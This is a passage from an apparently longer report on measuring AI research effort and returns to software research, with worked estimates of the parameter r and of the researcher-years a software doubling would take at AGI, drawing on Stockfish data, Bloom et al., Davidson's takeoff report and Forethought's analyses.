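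To estimate each input's share of research spending, Ho and Whitfill start from OpenAI's 2024 budget, with $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing. Computing makes up 59% of that total. Its share rises to about 75% when they count only research staff, include stock-based pay and use a broader definition of research. They settle on the midpoint, about two thirds. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate that also puts researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of developing a model.

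Suppose, then, that people account for a third of spending and grow by 0.85 log points a year. Computing power accounts for the other two thirds and grows by 1.19, which is 3.3x a year, the growth rate of AI chips worldwide. The weighted average is

(1/3 × 0.85) + (2/3 × 1.19) = 1.08 log points a year

which is about 2.9x, compared with 2.3x for people alone. The exact shares hardly matter here. With the 59% share for computing power the answer is 1.05, and with the 75% share it is 1.11.

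The growth rates matter more. Ho and Whitfill use OpenAI's spending on computing power, which grew by about 1.3 log points a year, or 3.7x, and get 1.15. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending is growing 4x a year, which would give about 1.21. But Anthropic's figure isn't limited to research, and spending grows more slowly than computing power because a dollar buys more of it each year. The worldwide figure for chips avoids the price problem but is a poor guide to how many experiments any one company runs.

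In the invented field, the broader measure raises the estimate. If its total of 10,000 grows by 0.85 log points a year, the next doubling of running efficiency takes about 6,600 researcher-years. If it grows by 1.08, the doubling takes about 9,000. But one unit of effort now means a researcher together with the usual amount of computing power. An AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips supplies the labour without the extra experiments, so a forecaster can't just divide 9,000 by the number of AI researchers. Whether more labour can make up for missing computing power is a separate question.

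### What the companies haven't published

Much of the evidence for this broader measure is indirect. OpenAI spent only about 10% of its 2024 research computing on final training runs for released models and the rest on experiments and other work, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Other studies found similar proportions at Chinese companies. These proportions show how companies divide their computing power, but calculating the weights requires each input's share of all research spending, including salaries. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their experiments between, say, testing new architectures and improving data.

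There are no data on spending shares for AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish what they spend on running AI systems for research, and to break down their staff by seniority and by research or engineering role. They also note that there are hardly any estimates of spending on training data.

One way around the missing shares would be to subtract the rise in input prices from the growth of total research spending. But this requires a price index for AI research, and no existing index fits, because computing power gets cheaper quickly while wages don't. Public filings have allowed estimates of research computing costs for several laboratories, but they don't yet show how those costs changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies build the index themselves and publish it with their yearly totals.

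### Work that AI already does

Counting only human researchers leaves out the research that AI systems already do, and the error grows as AI becomes more useful. In the invented field, where cumulative effort doubles every year, 5,000 of the 10,000 researcher-years belong to the latest year. Suppose AI tools doubled everyone's output during that year. Because a researcher-year includes AI work of equal value, the year's true effort was 10,000 researcher-years, and the total tripled from 5,000 to 15,000 instead of doubling. Running efficiency grew 3.2x that year, so each doubling took about 6,000 researcher-years, compared with about 3,000 if only humans are counted.

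How large the effect was by 2026 is uncertain, because the best-known figures are self-reported and measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues collect several:

- Technical workers told METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's staff reported a gain of roughly 4x in the document the company published with its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.
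- Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these directly measures research effort. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x figure is very likely an overestimate. People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them, and a 2025 METR study found that AI tools slowed down the experienced programmers it tested. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because AI can easily produce long code and much of research is deciding what to try.

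Even a true fourfold gain in people's output would raise research effort by much less, because people are only one of its inputs. If they account for a third of spending, a 4x gain in their output raises the weighted measure by about 1.6x. Suppose the gain built up from nothing over 15 months, starting in early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. Research effort, including computing power, would then have grown at about 4.2x a year instead of 2.9x. With METR's range of 1.4x to 2x, it would have grown at 3.2x to 3.5x. These differences are large enough to change the estimated research effort needed for a doubling, but much smaller than the eightfold figure for code might suggest.

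OpenAI's hundredfold increase is also easy to overinterpret. Suppose that running AI for coding had reached 10% of research spending by the end of the six months, with everything else steady. It would have started at about 0.1% and had little weight in the average for most of that time. Adding up its contribution month by month gives only about 10% more research effort over the half-year. Cunningham and colleagues leave AI labour out of their main calculation because they assume its share of spending is still low.

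But this calculation counts only the quantity of computing power, and the models running on it have improved. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from older work by Epoch AI that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, makes a given amount of AI labour worth 16% to 35% more. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so the same computing power would be worth 11 to 120 times as much. The estimate is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks, so even this range may be too narrow. Adding AI labour as a separate input in this way and also multiplying human output by a survey figure would count the same help twice.

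This problem has little effect on most of the older estimates. AI supplied little of the research effort behind software progress measured up to 2023 or 2024, so headcount was a reasonable measure of labour. For later years, forecasters also need to decide whether their standard researcher works with AI tools, and to use the same standard for the AGI workforce. If they measure past effort in years of work by researchers with tools that double their output, but measure the AGI workforce against researchers without those tools, the next doubling will look twice as fast as it should.

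## Estimating how fast returns diminish

Forecasters can estimate r, the number of software doublings for each doubling of cumulative research effort, from past growth rates. The usual shortcut is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort.

### The shortcut

The Jones equation justifies this shortcut on a steady growth path, where

r = g_A / g_E

Here g_A is the yearly growth of software efficiency and g_E is the yearly growth of effort. Both rates have to be in log points. A 3x gain in software is 1.10 log points and a 2.34x rise in headcount is 0.85, so r is 1.10/0.85, or about 1.29. Dividing the percentage increases, 200% and 134%, would give 1.5, which is too high.

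That calculation uses only OpenAI's headcount. The broader measure of effort, which includes computing power, grows by 1.08 log points a year and gives an r of about 1.02. In the invented field with 10,000 researcher-years of work so far, the next doubling would cost about 7,100 researcher-years at the higher r and 9,800 at the lower one. (With the broader measure, each researcher-year includes the usual computing power.)

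Changing the growth rates themselves makes much more difference. This table shows r for three rates of software progress and three measures of effort:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Research staff across the whole sector (1.23x a year) | OpenAI's headcount (2.3x) | People and computing power (2.9x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 2.0 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 3x | 5.3 | 1.29 | 1.02 |
| 10x | 11 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

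The values in the corners of the table are extreme, but every row and column uses a published rate. Forecasters often choose values just above 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden use 1.2 in a later forecast, and Tadepalli arrives at 1.07. At such values, a small error in either growth rate could change the prediction from accelerating to slowing progress.

### Chess engines

The best data come from computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, test proposed changes on a shared platform called Fishtest. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day, and software efficiency by Stockfish's Elo rating, the standard score for playing strength. The developers had already worked out how much the rating rises when the engine gets more computing time, so a higher rating can be converted into an equivalent saving in computing power. By that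 conversion, a gain of about 99 Elo points equals one doubling of software efficiency.

This gave 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024, enough to fit the Jones equation without assuming steady growth. Erdil and colleagues added random noise to the equation. They also allowed for sudden jumps, because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

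For the chess engine, the estimates are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, which makes r about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by about 31%, and each doubling of efficiency would take 2.3 times as many tests as the one before. Returns diminish slightly too fast for a self-improving chess engine to accelerate, although the data are also consistent with an r of 1.

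Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the shortcut of dividing the two rates gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. In the invented field, the next doubling would take about 3,300 researcher-years with an r of 2.4 and about 13,200 with the fitted value.

The shortcut goes wrong because it attributes all progress to the *growth* of effort. A team that never grows can still improve its software, and dividing that improvement by zero growth would imply infinite returns. Erdil and colleagues show that the shortcut works well if effort keeps rising and λ is large. For Stockfish, λ was small, so the rise in testing explained only part of the progress.

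Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than those for other software because the data are much better. But a Fishtest run uses computing time as well as a developer's idea, so doubling the tests isn't the same as doubling the researchers. Developers may also run more tests when they see promising ideas. Some of the link between testing and progress would then exist because the prospect of progress leads to more testing, and Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for that.

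### Fields with only one growth rate

Most software has no record as detailed as Stockfish's. For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers in that field.

| Field | Doubling time of efficiency | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
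| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles), 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits), 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The estimates of r come from Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it as data come in. The starting range had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5. For computer vision, one growth rate narrowed that interval to between 0.82 and 2.42.

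The range narrows a lot for an estimate based on one growth rate, partly because of the method's assumptions. Erdil and colleagues chose the starting range so that effort and efficiency would typically grow exponentially together, the situation in which the shortcut works. For computer vision, the result is almost the same as the shortcut's 1.45. With only one growth rate, they also couldn't check whether the Jones equation fits these fields.

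Some of the growth rates are doubtful. The highest estimate of r, for SAT solvers, assumes that their efficiency doubled every two years. Erdil and colleagues inferred this from the abstract of another paper, which reported that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. They assumed that hardware had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law.

The estimate for computer vision depends heavily on which study of software progress it uses. The r of 1.45 assumes a doubling every nine months, but Hernandez and Brown found a doubling every 16 months for image classifiers. Substituting their rate into the shortcut, with the same growth in authors, lowers r to about 0.8, which no longer implies that progress could accelerate. Both studies measure training efficiency in image recognition, though they cover slightly different years.

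None of these results translates directly into a larger AI workforce. The computer vision figure is about training a model, not running one, and the reinforcement learning figure is about how much practice a system needs.

### Language models

Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to language models. Measuring effort by the number of published papers, they got a central estimate of 1.89, compared with 1.26 for computer vision. The whole 90% interval for language models was above 1, but it overlapped a lot with the intervals for other fields.

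Their other calculation used OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power. They assumed that software grew by 1.1 log points a year and calculated from the two inputs that effort grew by about 1.15, which gives an r of about 0.96. Their estimates for language models therefore range from just under 1 to almost 2, even though they assumed software progress of roughly 3x a year in both calculations.

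Ho and Whitfill think including academic work would probably raise the estimate based on OpenAI, because academic staff and computing power have likely grown more slowly than OpenAI's. The same number of software doublings would then have taken fewer doublings of effort.

Forethought's report, by Eth and Davidson, gives a best guess of 1 to 4 for r in AI software, before allowing for a fixed stock of chips. They gave most weight to the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and to early work suggesting that r for language models was at least as high. They also found that the median algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year, while measures of research effort, such as the number of programmers and computer science degrees in the United States, grew by about 7% a year. This suggests an r of about 4 for algorithms in general, though Eth and Davidson don't put much trust in this figure.

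Eth and Davidson then adjusted r upwards for progress that the data leave out. Better prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding add to the gains from better training, as do methods that make a model run faster. They thought these improvements could raise r by up to a factor of two, and allowed about another factor of two for new capabilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture.

These adjustments are reasonable guesses, not measurements. Anson Ho's estimate of 10x a year, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, covers all stages of training. It already includes many of the gains from fine-tuning, so adding them again would count them twice. Prompting and fine-tuning also take researchers, and leaving those people out of the count would make returns look too high. In the invented field, the next doubling would take 10,000 researcher-years at the bottom of Forethought's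 range and about 1,900 at the top.

### Comparisons with chips and the economy

Estimates for other technologies vary even more. Shulman's figures for the growth of computing power per dollar imply an r of nearly 5. Forethought reports Davidson's estimates of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, but warns that these may be somewhat too high.

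Bloom and colleagues found an r of only about 0.32 for the whole US economy. They measured progress by total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. At that value of r, each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as much research as the one before, compared with about 15% more at an r of 5.

It isn't clear which of these is the better guide to AI. Chips are the closer comparison, because chips and AI software are both narrow technologies that have improved very quickly. But the estimate for chips is also open to dispute. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2021 critique by Guzey and co-authors, who argued that Bloom's results, especially for Moore's law, change under other reasonable measures of research effort.

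The estimates also come from a selected sample, because Bloom and colleagues examined many technologies but published only those for which they could match research effort to results. They wanted to include the falling price of light, for example, but too many kinds of research had contributed to it, from better electric generators to the discovery of LEDs. AI software is similarly difficult because it draws on statistics, computer vision, chip design and much else.

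When Erdil and colleagues refitted the data for the US economy, they got an r of about 0.25. They also found surprisingly weak evidence that the number of researchers had affected productivity at all. A model in which research effort had no effect (λ = 0) fitted the data almost as well, and they couldn't rule it out with a statistical test. An estimate of r that assumes researchers matter is therefore based partly on the belief, which almost everyone holds, that research affects productivity.

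### Why the data say so little about r

US research effort and productivity rose together so smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, that their separate effects are hard to estimate. If productivity growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, that could mean that researchers matter a great deal and ideas have become much harder to find, or that both effects are weak. Telling these explanations apart requires data from periods when effort and productivity moved separately.

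As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective number of observations for estimating λ and β separately by 1 − ρ². In the US study, ρ = 0.974, so the 67 years of data are worth about three. An analyst who assumes that research has some effect can still estimate the ratio λ/β fairly well, but also needs λ to forecast dates.

Estimation is harder for most AI software because only one average growth rate is available. The Jones equation has three unknown constants, so fitting it takes at least four measurements of efficiency at different dates, and more if they are noisy. With fewer, the analyst has to fill the gap with assumptions. In Ho and Whitfill's work and in three of the four fields above, the central estimates of λ were well above 1, meaning that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic but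 hope that the ratio is still about right.

It is also hard to tell how much each input contributed, because AI laboratories have hired more people, bought more chips and collected more data at the same time. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and two versions of their model led to opposite conclusions about whether researchers can make up for a lack of computing power.

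Growth in effort has not been steady either. In the earlier example, effort grew 23% a year for decades and then 2.3-fold a year for three years after a breakthrough product. If the true r and λ are both 1, software efficiency rises in proportion to cumulative effort. Both rise almost fourfold over those three years, or about 0.44 log points a year. An analyst who divides this by the annual growth in effort (0.83 log points) gets an r of 0.53 and wrongly concludes that progress would slow down. This error makes returns look too low, whereas the shortcut made Stockfish's look too high.

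The pace of software progress may have changed as well. Ho and Whitfill assume it was constant, but they consider the evidence for this weak and note that reasoning models may have sped it up. If software growth rose from 3x to 10x a year while effort kept growing at the same rate, the field wasn't on a steady growth path, and the shortcut isn't valid for either period.

Research done this year may not improve a released model until next year. On a steady growth path, this delay doesn't change r, because last year's effort was growing at the same rate as this year's, but it does reduce the number of researcher-years needed for a doubling. In the invented field, if effort grows by 0.85 log points a year and ideas take a year to have an effect, today's software is the product of about 4,300 researcher-years instead of 10,000. At an r of 1.29, the next doubling then takes about 3,000 researcher-years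 instead of 7,100.

### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill conclude that analysts have already learned most of what they can from the existing data and would now learn more from experiments. They propose testing how much software progress comes from better training data by changing the data while holding the algorithms fixed. They also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group improves the software. Randomizing the budgets would break the link between the number of researchers and computing power that makes the historical record hard to interpret. Another set of experiments would test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones.

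These experiments would address the problems above more directly than another statistical model. But they would be expensive, and Ho and Whitfill doubt that they would settle the matter. Testing whether an idea works at the largest scale takes a training run at that scale, which only a few companies can afford. A randomised trial would probably cover a few months and a few dozen people, while the forecast is about an AI workforce thousands of times larger.

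Some sceptics doubt that new experiments would add much to what machine learning researchers already publish. They would rather study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data or its difficulty in learning on the job. That would help predict when AI can replace researchers, but it wouldn't show how much work a software doubling takes once it can, so it can't replace measuring r.

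The results might also be hard to interpret. Ho and Whitfill think that a software intelligence explosion would look less likely if most progress came from better data. But they point out that AI systems can improve data too, by filtering it, checking answers and building practice environments. An experiment on the role of data would therefore need a follow-up on how much of that work AI can do.

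### Looking for a straight line

There is a way to check the model itself if an analyst has measurements from several dates. When λ = 1, adding up the Jones equation over time gives

A^β = constant + βθ × C

where C is cumulative research effort. Once software is far more efficient than it was at the start, the constant hardly matters, so A^β is proportional to C. Taking logarithms gives

log A = r × log C + another constant

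A plot of log efficiency against log cumulative effort should therefore be a straight line with slope r. This is a stricter test than the shortcut, because the line should stay straight even if hiring suddenly speeds up. If λ is below 1, a burst of hiring adds proportionally less progress, and the line bends downwards for a while.

Efficiency and effort should both be plotted on logarithmic scales. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, so a plot of log efficiency against effort on a linear scale flattens out. Progress can then appear to have stalled even when returns are diminishing exactly as the model predicts. A downward bend on a log-log plot would be more worrying, because it could mean that returns are diminishing faster than the model predicts, that the measure of effort is wrong or that the supply of computing power has changed.

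Forethought gives some reasons to expect a straight line. In many industries, each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by about the same percentage, and this pattern has lasted for decades for transistors and solar panels. But the pattern relates costs to cumulative production rather than to research, so it supports the model only indirectly.

The available figures for OpenAI since the release of ChatGPT allow an estimate of the slope but not a real test of it. If software improved 10x a year while headcount grew 2.3x, the slope is about 2.7. It falls to about 1.8 if effort is measured only by the growth of computing power (3.7x), and to about 2 if computing power gets two thirds of the weight. All three estimates are comfortably above 1. But if software improved only 3x a year, the weighted slope is 0.96, so the uncertainty about software progress is enough to reverse the conclusion.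 Because these are average growth rates, they also can't show whether the slope changed over the period.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible, comes closer to providing the data for a proper test. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain, or almost five doublings. The records provide plenty of data on progress, but the test also requires the hours people spent on each improvement, including failed attempts, and these are harder to obtain.

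In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Calculating r from this estimate also requires the total spent so far. In the model, a 1% improvement requires cumulative effort to rise by about 1%/r, so $2,500 is consistent with a total of $250,000 and an r of 1, or a total of $500,000 and an r of 2.

But it is quite informative about the *next* doubling:

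| r | Implied labour spent so far | Cost of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $125,000 | $375,000 |
| 1 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 2 | $500,000 | about $207,000 |
| 5 | $1.25 million | about $186,000 |

When the labour needed for a small improvement is known, a tenfold difference in r changes the estimate for a doubling by only a factor of two. In the invented field, where the total was fixed and that labour was unknown, raising r from 0.5 to 2 changed the answer by a factor of seven. If AI companies measured how much research labour a 1% efficiency gain now takes, they could estimate the researcher-years for their next doubling without knowing r precisely.

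The speedrun's figures don't apply to those companies. METR cautions that training a model with 124 million parameters probably looks very different from training one with more than 100 billion. Contributors also often borrow ideas from published papers, and the cost of their labour doesn't include the research behind those papers. Even an accurate figure for the next doubling would be out of date by the time AGI arrives, because software will have doubled further by then. If ideas keep getting harder to find, each doubling will take more research effort than the last, by an amount that depends on r.

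## Projecting the cost of a doubling to the arrival of AGI

To project the number of researcher-years a doubling takes today forward to AGI, a forecaster needs to know how many times software will double before then and how much more research each doubling takes than the one before.

### The formula

When λ = 1 (no duplicated work), software efficiency A is proportional to C^r, where C is cumulative research effort. This leads to the formula already used for the invented field:

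cost of the next doubling = C × (2^(1/r) − 1)

Once researchers have done that work, C is 2^(1/r) times as large, and the following doubling costs 2^(1/r) times as much. The same thing happens at every later doubling, so

cost after n further doublings = today's cost × 2^(n/r)

If r is 1 and software will double three times before AGI, the cost rises eightfold. If r is 2, it rises 2.8-fold.

The exponent n/r is the number of times cumulative effort doubles before AGI arrives, so the researcher-years needed to double software rise by the same factor as cumulative effort. Forecasters can either predict how many times software will double and use r to calculate this rise, or predict how much research people will do before AGI, which doesn't require r for this step.

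### An example with 2,000 researchers

The hypothetical field in earlier sections started with a total of 10,000 researcher-years. Forecasters seldom know such a total and more often start with a headcount and a growth rate. Suppose 2,000 researchers work on AI software, their number grows by 0.85 log points (2.3x) a year, and software efficiency triples every year. The headcount is invented, but its growth rate is close to that of OpenAI's hiring, and the growth rate of efficiency is close to the older estimates for training.

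On a steady growth path, the cost of the next doubling takes three steps to work out:

- These growth rates give an r of 1.29, as in the earlier estimate from OpenAI's headcount.
- Yearly effort is 0.85 times cumulative effort, so the field has done 2,000/0.85, or about 2,350 researcher-years of work.
- One more doubling raises that total by a factor of 2^(1/1.29), or 1.71, so it costs 0.71 × 2,350, or about 1,670 researcher-years.

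The workforce grows from 2,000 to about 3,400 during the doubling, so multiplying the starting headcount by the doubling time gives an estimate that is a quarter too low. Software that triples every year doubles in 0.63 years, and 2,000 × 0.63 is about 1,260 researcher-years.

The table below starts from 1,670 researcher-years and projects how many a doubling would take when AGI arrives, for four values of r. The lowest is the estimate for the chess engine Stockfish, and 1.29 is the value from the example.

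| r | Cost of each doubling, relative to the one before | Cost after 3 further doublings | Cost after 10 further doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 2.3 times | about 20,500 researcher-years | about 7.1 million |
| 1 | 2 times | about 13,400 | about 1.7 million |
| 1.29 | 1.7 times | about 8,400 | about 360,000 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | about 4,700 | about 53,000 |

The highest and lowest projections of the researcher-years needed for the next doubling differ about fourfold after three doublings and about 130-fold after ten. So the nearer AGI is, the less r affects the researcher-years needed for the first doubling after it arrives.

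All four rows start from the same number of researcher-years per doubling, even though the formula for that number includes r. This is a reasonable simplification because the current headcount and pace of software progress roughly determine how many researcher-years a doubling takes now. If 2,000 researchers triple software efficiency every year, a doubling takes about 1,970 researcher-years with an r of 0.83, which implies faster growth in headcount, and about 1,510 with an r of 2, which implies slower growth. That difference is small compared with the ones in the table.

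If AGI is only three doublings away, it may be more useful to count researchers carefully than to refine r. Moving r from 1 to 1.29 changes the answer by a factor of 1.6, whereas different ways of counting the staff of four AI companies changed the estimated effort per doubling almost fourfold. At ten doublings, the same change in r matters nearly fivefold. (Even when AGI is close, r still determines whether progress speeds up or slows down *after* the first doubling.)

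### How many doublings remain

"Near" here means few software doublings away, and how many years those doublings take depends on how fast software improves. Ten doublings take a little over six years if software efficiency triples every year, but three years if it rises tenfold every year.

The number of researcher-years also depends on hardware. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, treats AGI as arriving when some training run has enough effective compute. Effective compute grows as developers spend more on the run, each dollar buys more computing power, and better software gets more out of that computing power. Its growth rate in log points is the sum of the growth rates of these three factors.

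In one of Davidson's examples, AGI needs a million times more effective compute than some weaker AI, which is about 20 doublings. Spending grows by 0.3 log points a year, and computing power per dollar and software efficiency grow by 0.4 each. Effective compute therefore grows by 1.1 log points a year, and reaching AGI takes about 13 years. Software accounts for 0.4/1.1 of the growth, or a little over 7 of the 20 doublings. If the 2,000-researcher field has that many software doublings left before AGI, and r is 1.29, the cost per doubling rises about 49-fold to 82,000 researcher-years.

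Now suppose developers increase their spending much faster, by 0.97 log points a year. Davidson guesses that this could happen for a while once governments and large companies recognise how much money advanced AI could make. Software then supplies only about 4.5 of the 20 doublings, and the next software doubling at AGI would take about 19,000 researcher-years. Developers who buy more chips reach AGI with less efficient software, which is easier to improve.

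It is risky to combine one forecast's date for AGI with another's rate of software progress. An early date may be based on very large training runs, in which case software will have doubled fewer times by then. The same date may instead be based on fast software progress, in which case each doubling will take many more researcher-years by then.

### Starting from the workforce at arrival

A forecaster can also skip the history and estimate the cost directly:

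cost of a doubling ≈ headcount when AGI arrives × doubling time

If AGI arrives in five years and the field in the example keeps growing steadily, it will have about 140,000 researchers by then. Multiplying by 0.63 years gives 88,000 researcher-years. Allowing for hiring during the doubling raises this to 117,000, which matches the projection formula's result.

The two methods agree here because the field is on a steady growth path. To see why, write L for headcount and g for its growth rate in log points. On such a path, cumulative effort C is L/g, and the doubling time T is ln 2/(r × g), where ln 2 is about 0.69. During one doubling the workforce grows by a factor of e^(gT), which equals 2^(1/r). Adding up everyone's work over that time gives

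(L/g) × (e^(gT) − 1) = C × (2^(1/r) − 1)

and the right-hand side is the cost in the projection formula.

Unless growth is steady, the methods generally agree only by coincidence. If software efficiency (A) is proportional to C^r, where C is cumulative effort, a 1% rise in C raises A by r%. Software efficiency therefore grows at a rate of r × L/C, where L/C is the growth rate of cumulative effort. That rate stays constant only if L/C does, which happens only on a steady growth path. So a forecaster who carries today's doubling time forward to AGI is assuming steady growth.

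The shortcut can be badly wrong when hiring slows. Suppose the workforce in the example stops growing after two years, at about 10,900 people, but AGI still arrives in year five because developers buy enough extra chips. By then the field has done about 45,700 researcher-years of work, and the next doubling takes about 32,400 more. The shortcut multiplies 10,900 people by the old doubling time of 0.63 years and gets 6,900, which is almost five times too low. Software progress has slowed because the workforce stopped growing, so human researchers would need about three years for the next doubling.

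Without extra chips to make up for the lost progress, the slowdown delays AGI. In the steady case, software would have doubled almost eight times in the five years. If AGI needs all of those doublings, a workforce that stayed at 10,900 researchers would take about 16 years to achieve them. The next doubling would still take 117,000 researcher-years, because the same software progress requires the same cumulative effort however many years it is spread over. The shortcut would still give 6,900 researcher-years.

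A hiring boom causes the opposite error. If the field suddenly grew from 2,000 researchers to 4,000, its past work would be the same, so the next doubling would still take about 1,670 researcher-years but would finish sooner. Multiplying the new headcount by the old doubling time gives about 2,500 researcher-years, which is too high.

AI systems that help with research before AGI have much the same effect as extra staff. Suppose they doubled every researcher's output in the last of the five years. That year accounts for 57% of the human work in the example, so cumulative effort would be 57% higher, and the next doubling would take about 184,000 researcher-years instead of 117,000. But if AGI arrives at a fixed level of software, the help makes it arrive sooner without changing how many researcher-years the next doubling takes.

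One version of the shortcut doesn't require counting researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months. In its scenario, each human researcher at a company is replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much research labour, whether the company has 500 researchers or 5,000. Without duplicated work or a shortage of computing power, a doubling would take 1/900 of three months. (Forethought's median estimate, after allowing for such problems, is that software progress becomes 8 times as fast.) The method still assumes steady growth, because software has to be doubling every three months just before the AI systems take over.

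### Davidson's four million researcher-years

The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that doubling AI software when AGI arrives would take roughly 4 million researcher-years. Davidson guessed that 20,000 high-quality researchers worked on AI software and that it doubled about every two years, which makes 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. He then assumed that this number would be about 100 times higher by the time AGI arrives.

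The factor of 100 comes from the growth of research effort. If cumulative effort grows by 0.23 log points a year for 20 years, it rises by a factor of e^(0.23 × 20), or about 100, and so do the researcher-years needed per doubling. Davidson expected real spending on software research to grow by 0.25 log points a year and subtracted 0.02 for rising salaries.

Davidson called this a very rough estimate and warned readers not to trust the exact numbers. He got the 20,000 researchers by multiplying DeepMind's staff, which he put at 1,000 people, by 20, and he wrote that the multiple was a guess that someone could easily improve on. His post about the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, puts spending on AI software research at about $20 billion a year, or $1 million a researcher. This isn't independent evidence for the headcount, because he also estimated total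 spending as a multiple of DeepMind's, which was about $1 billion a year.

The computer model that accompanies the report starts with a very different number, 1.6 million people doing software research in 2022. Davidson multiplied the world's population by software research's share of the world economy, about 0.02%, to get this. He acknowledged that the result was 10 to 100 times too high, because AI researchers earn far more than the average person and use more expensive equipment. The error barely affects his dates for AGI, which depend mostly on how soon developers can afford a large enough training run. But calculating researcher-years from the model's headcount would give 3.2 million for a doubling in 2022 and 320 million at AGI.

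His arithmetic also treats the headcount as constant during each doubling. If the headcount starts at 20,000 and grows by 0.23 log points a year, the researchers do about 51,000 researcher-years of work in two years, and a doubling at AGI would take about 5 million. The projection formula with his preferred r of 1.25 gives about 6.4 million, partly because that r implies a slightly longer doubling time. These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about the headcount.

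That r of 1.25 is half the value suggested by Davidson's data. He started with Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time for image classifiers, or growth of 0.52 log points a year. For research effort he used a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who counted researchers publishing machine learning papers and weighted them by the average salary of scientists in their country. Adjusted for inflation, this measure grew by 0.20 log points a year in computer vision. The ratio of the two growth rates is about 2.5.

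Davidson halved it because progress on AGI might be slower than progress on a standard image test. He borrowed the adjustment from Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier forecast of AGI his report extends. She expected researchers to be less efficient at reducing the cost of training something nobody has built before than they are in image recognition, where they get quick feedback. People may also tend to measure progress in the fields where it is fastest. Against this, some new algorithms save more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. The choice of one half is a judgement, and Davidson's simulations allowed r to range from 0.8 to 5.

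This wide range doesn't affect the factor of 100, which comes from the growth of research effort. It would have mattered if Davidson had counted software doublings instead. If software doubled every two years, it would double ten times in 20 years. With an r of 1.25, the researcher-years needed for a doubling would then rise 256-fold, to about 10 million. With an r of 5 they would rise only fourfold, to 160,000, and with an r of 0.8 they would rise to about 230 million. Forecasting research effort gives a much narrower range, but it leaves open how good the software will be by then. A hundredfold rise in effort produces about 5 software doublings at an r of 0.8 and about 33 at an r of 5.

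Many forecasters now think 20 years is a long estimate. If AGI arrived after ten years at the same growth rate, the research needed for a doubling would have risen only tenfold, to 400,000 researcher-years. But research effort has grown faster than Davidson assumed, at least at the leading companies. If cumulative effort grew as fast as OpenAI's headcount has, it would rise 100-fold in less than five and a half years. However, cumulative effort responds slowly to faster hiring. Davidson points out that if the growth of yearly research on computer *hardware* rose from its recent rate of about 0.05 log points a year to 0.17, the growth of cumulative research would take more than ten years to reach the new rate.

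Davidson's definition of AGI is also broader than the one used here. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* defines it as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the rest of the economy, so AGI as defined here would arrive earlier, after less research. At his growth rate, the number of researcher-years needed halves for every three years earlier that AGI arrives. If AI could do all AI research three years before it could do everything else, the estimate would fall from 4 million researcher-years to 2 million.

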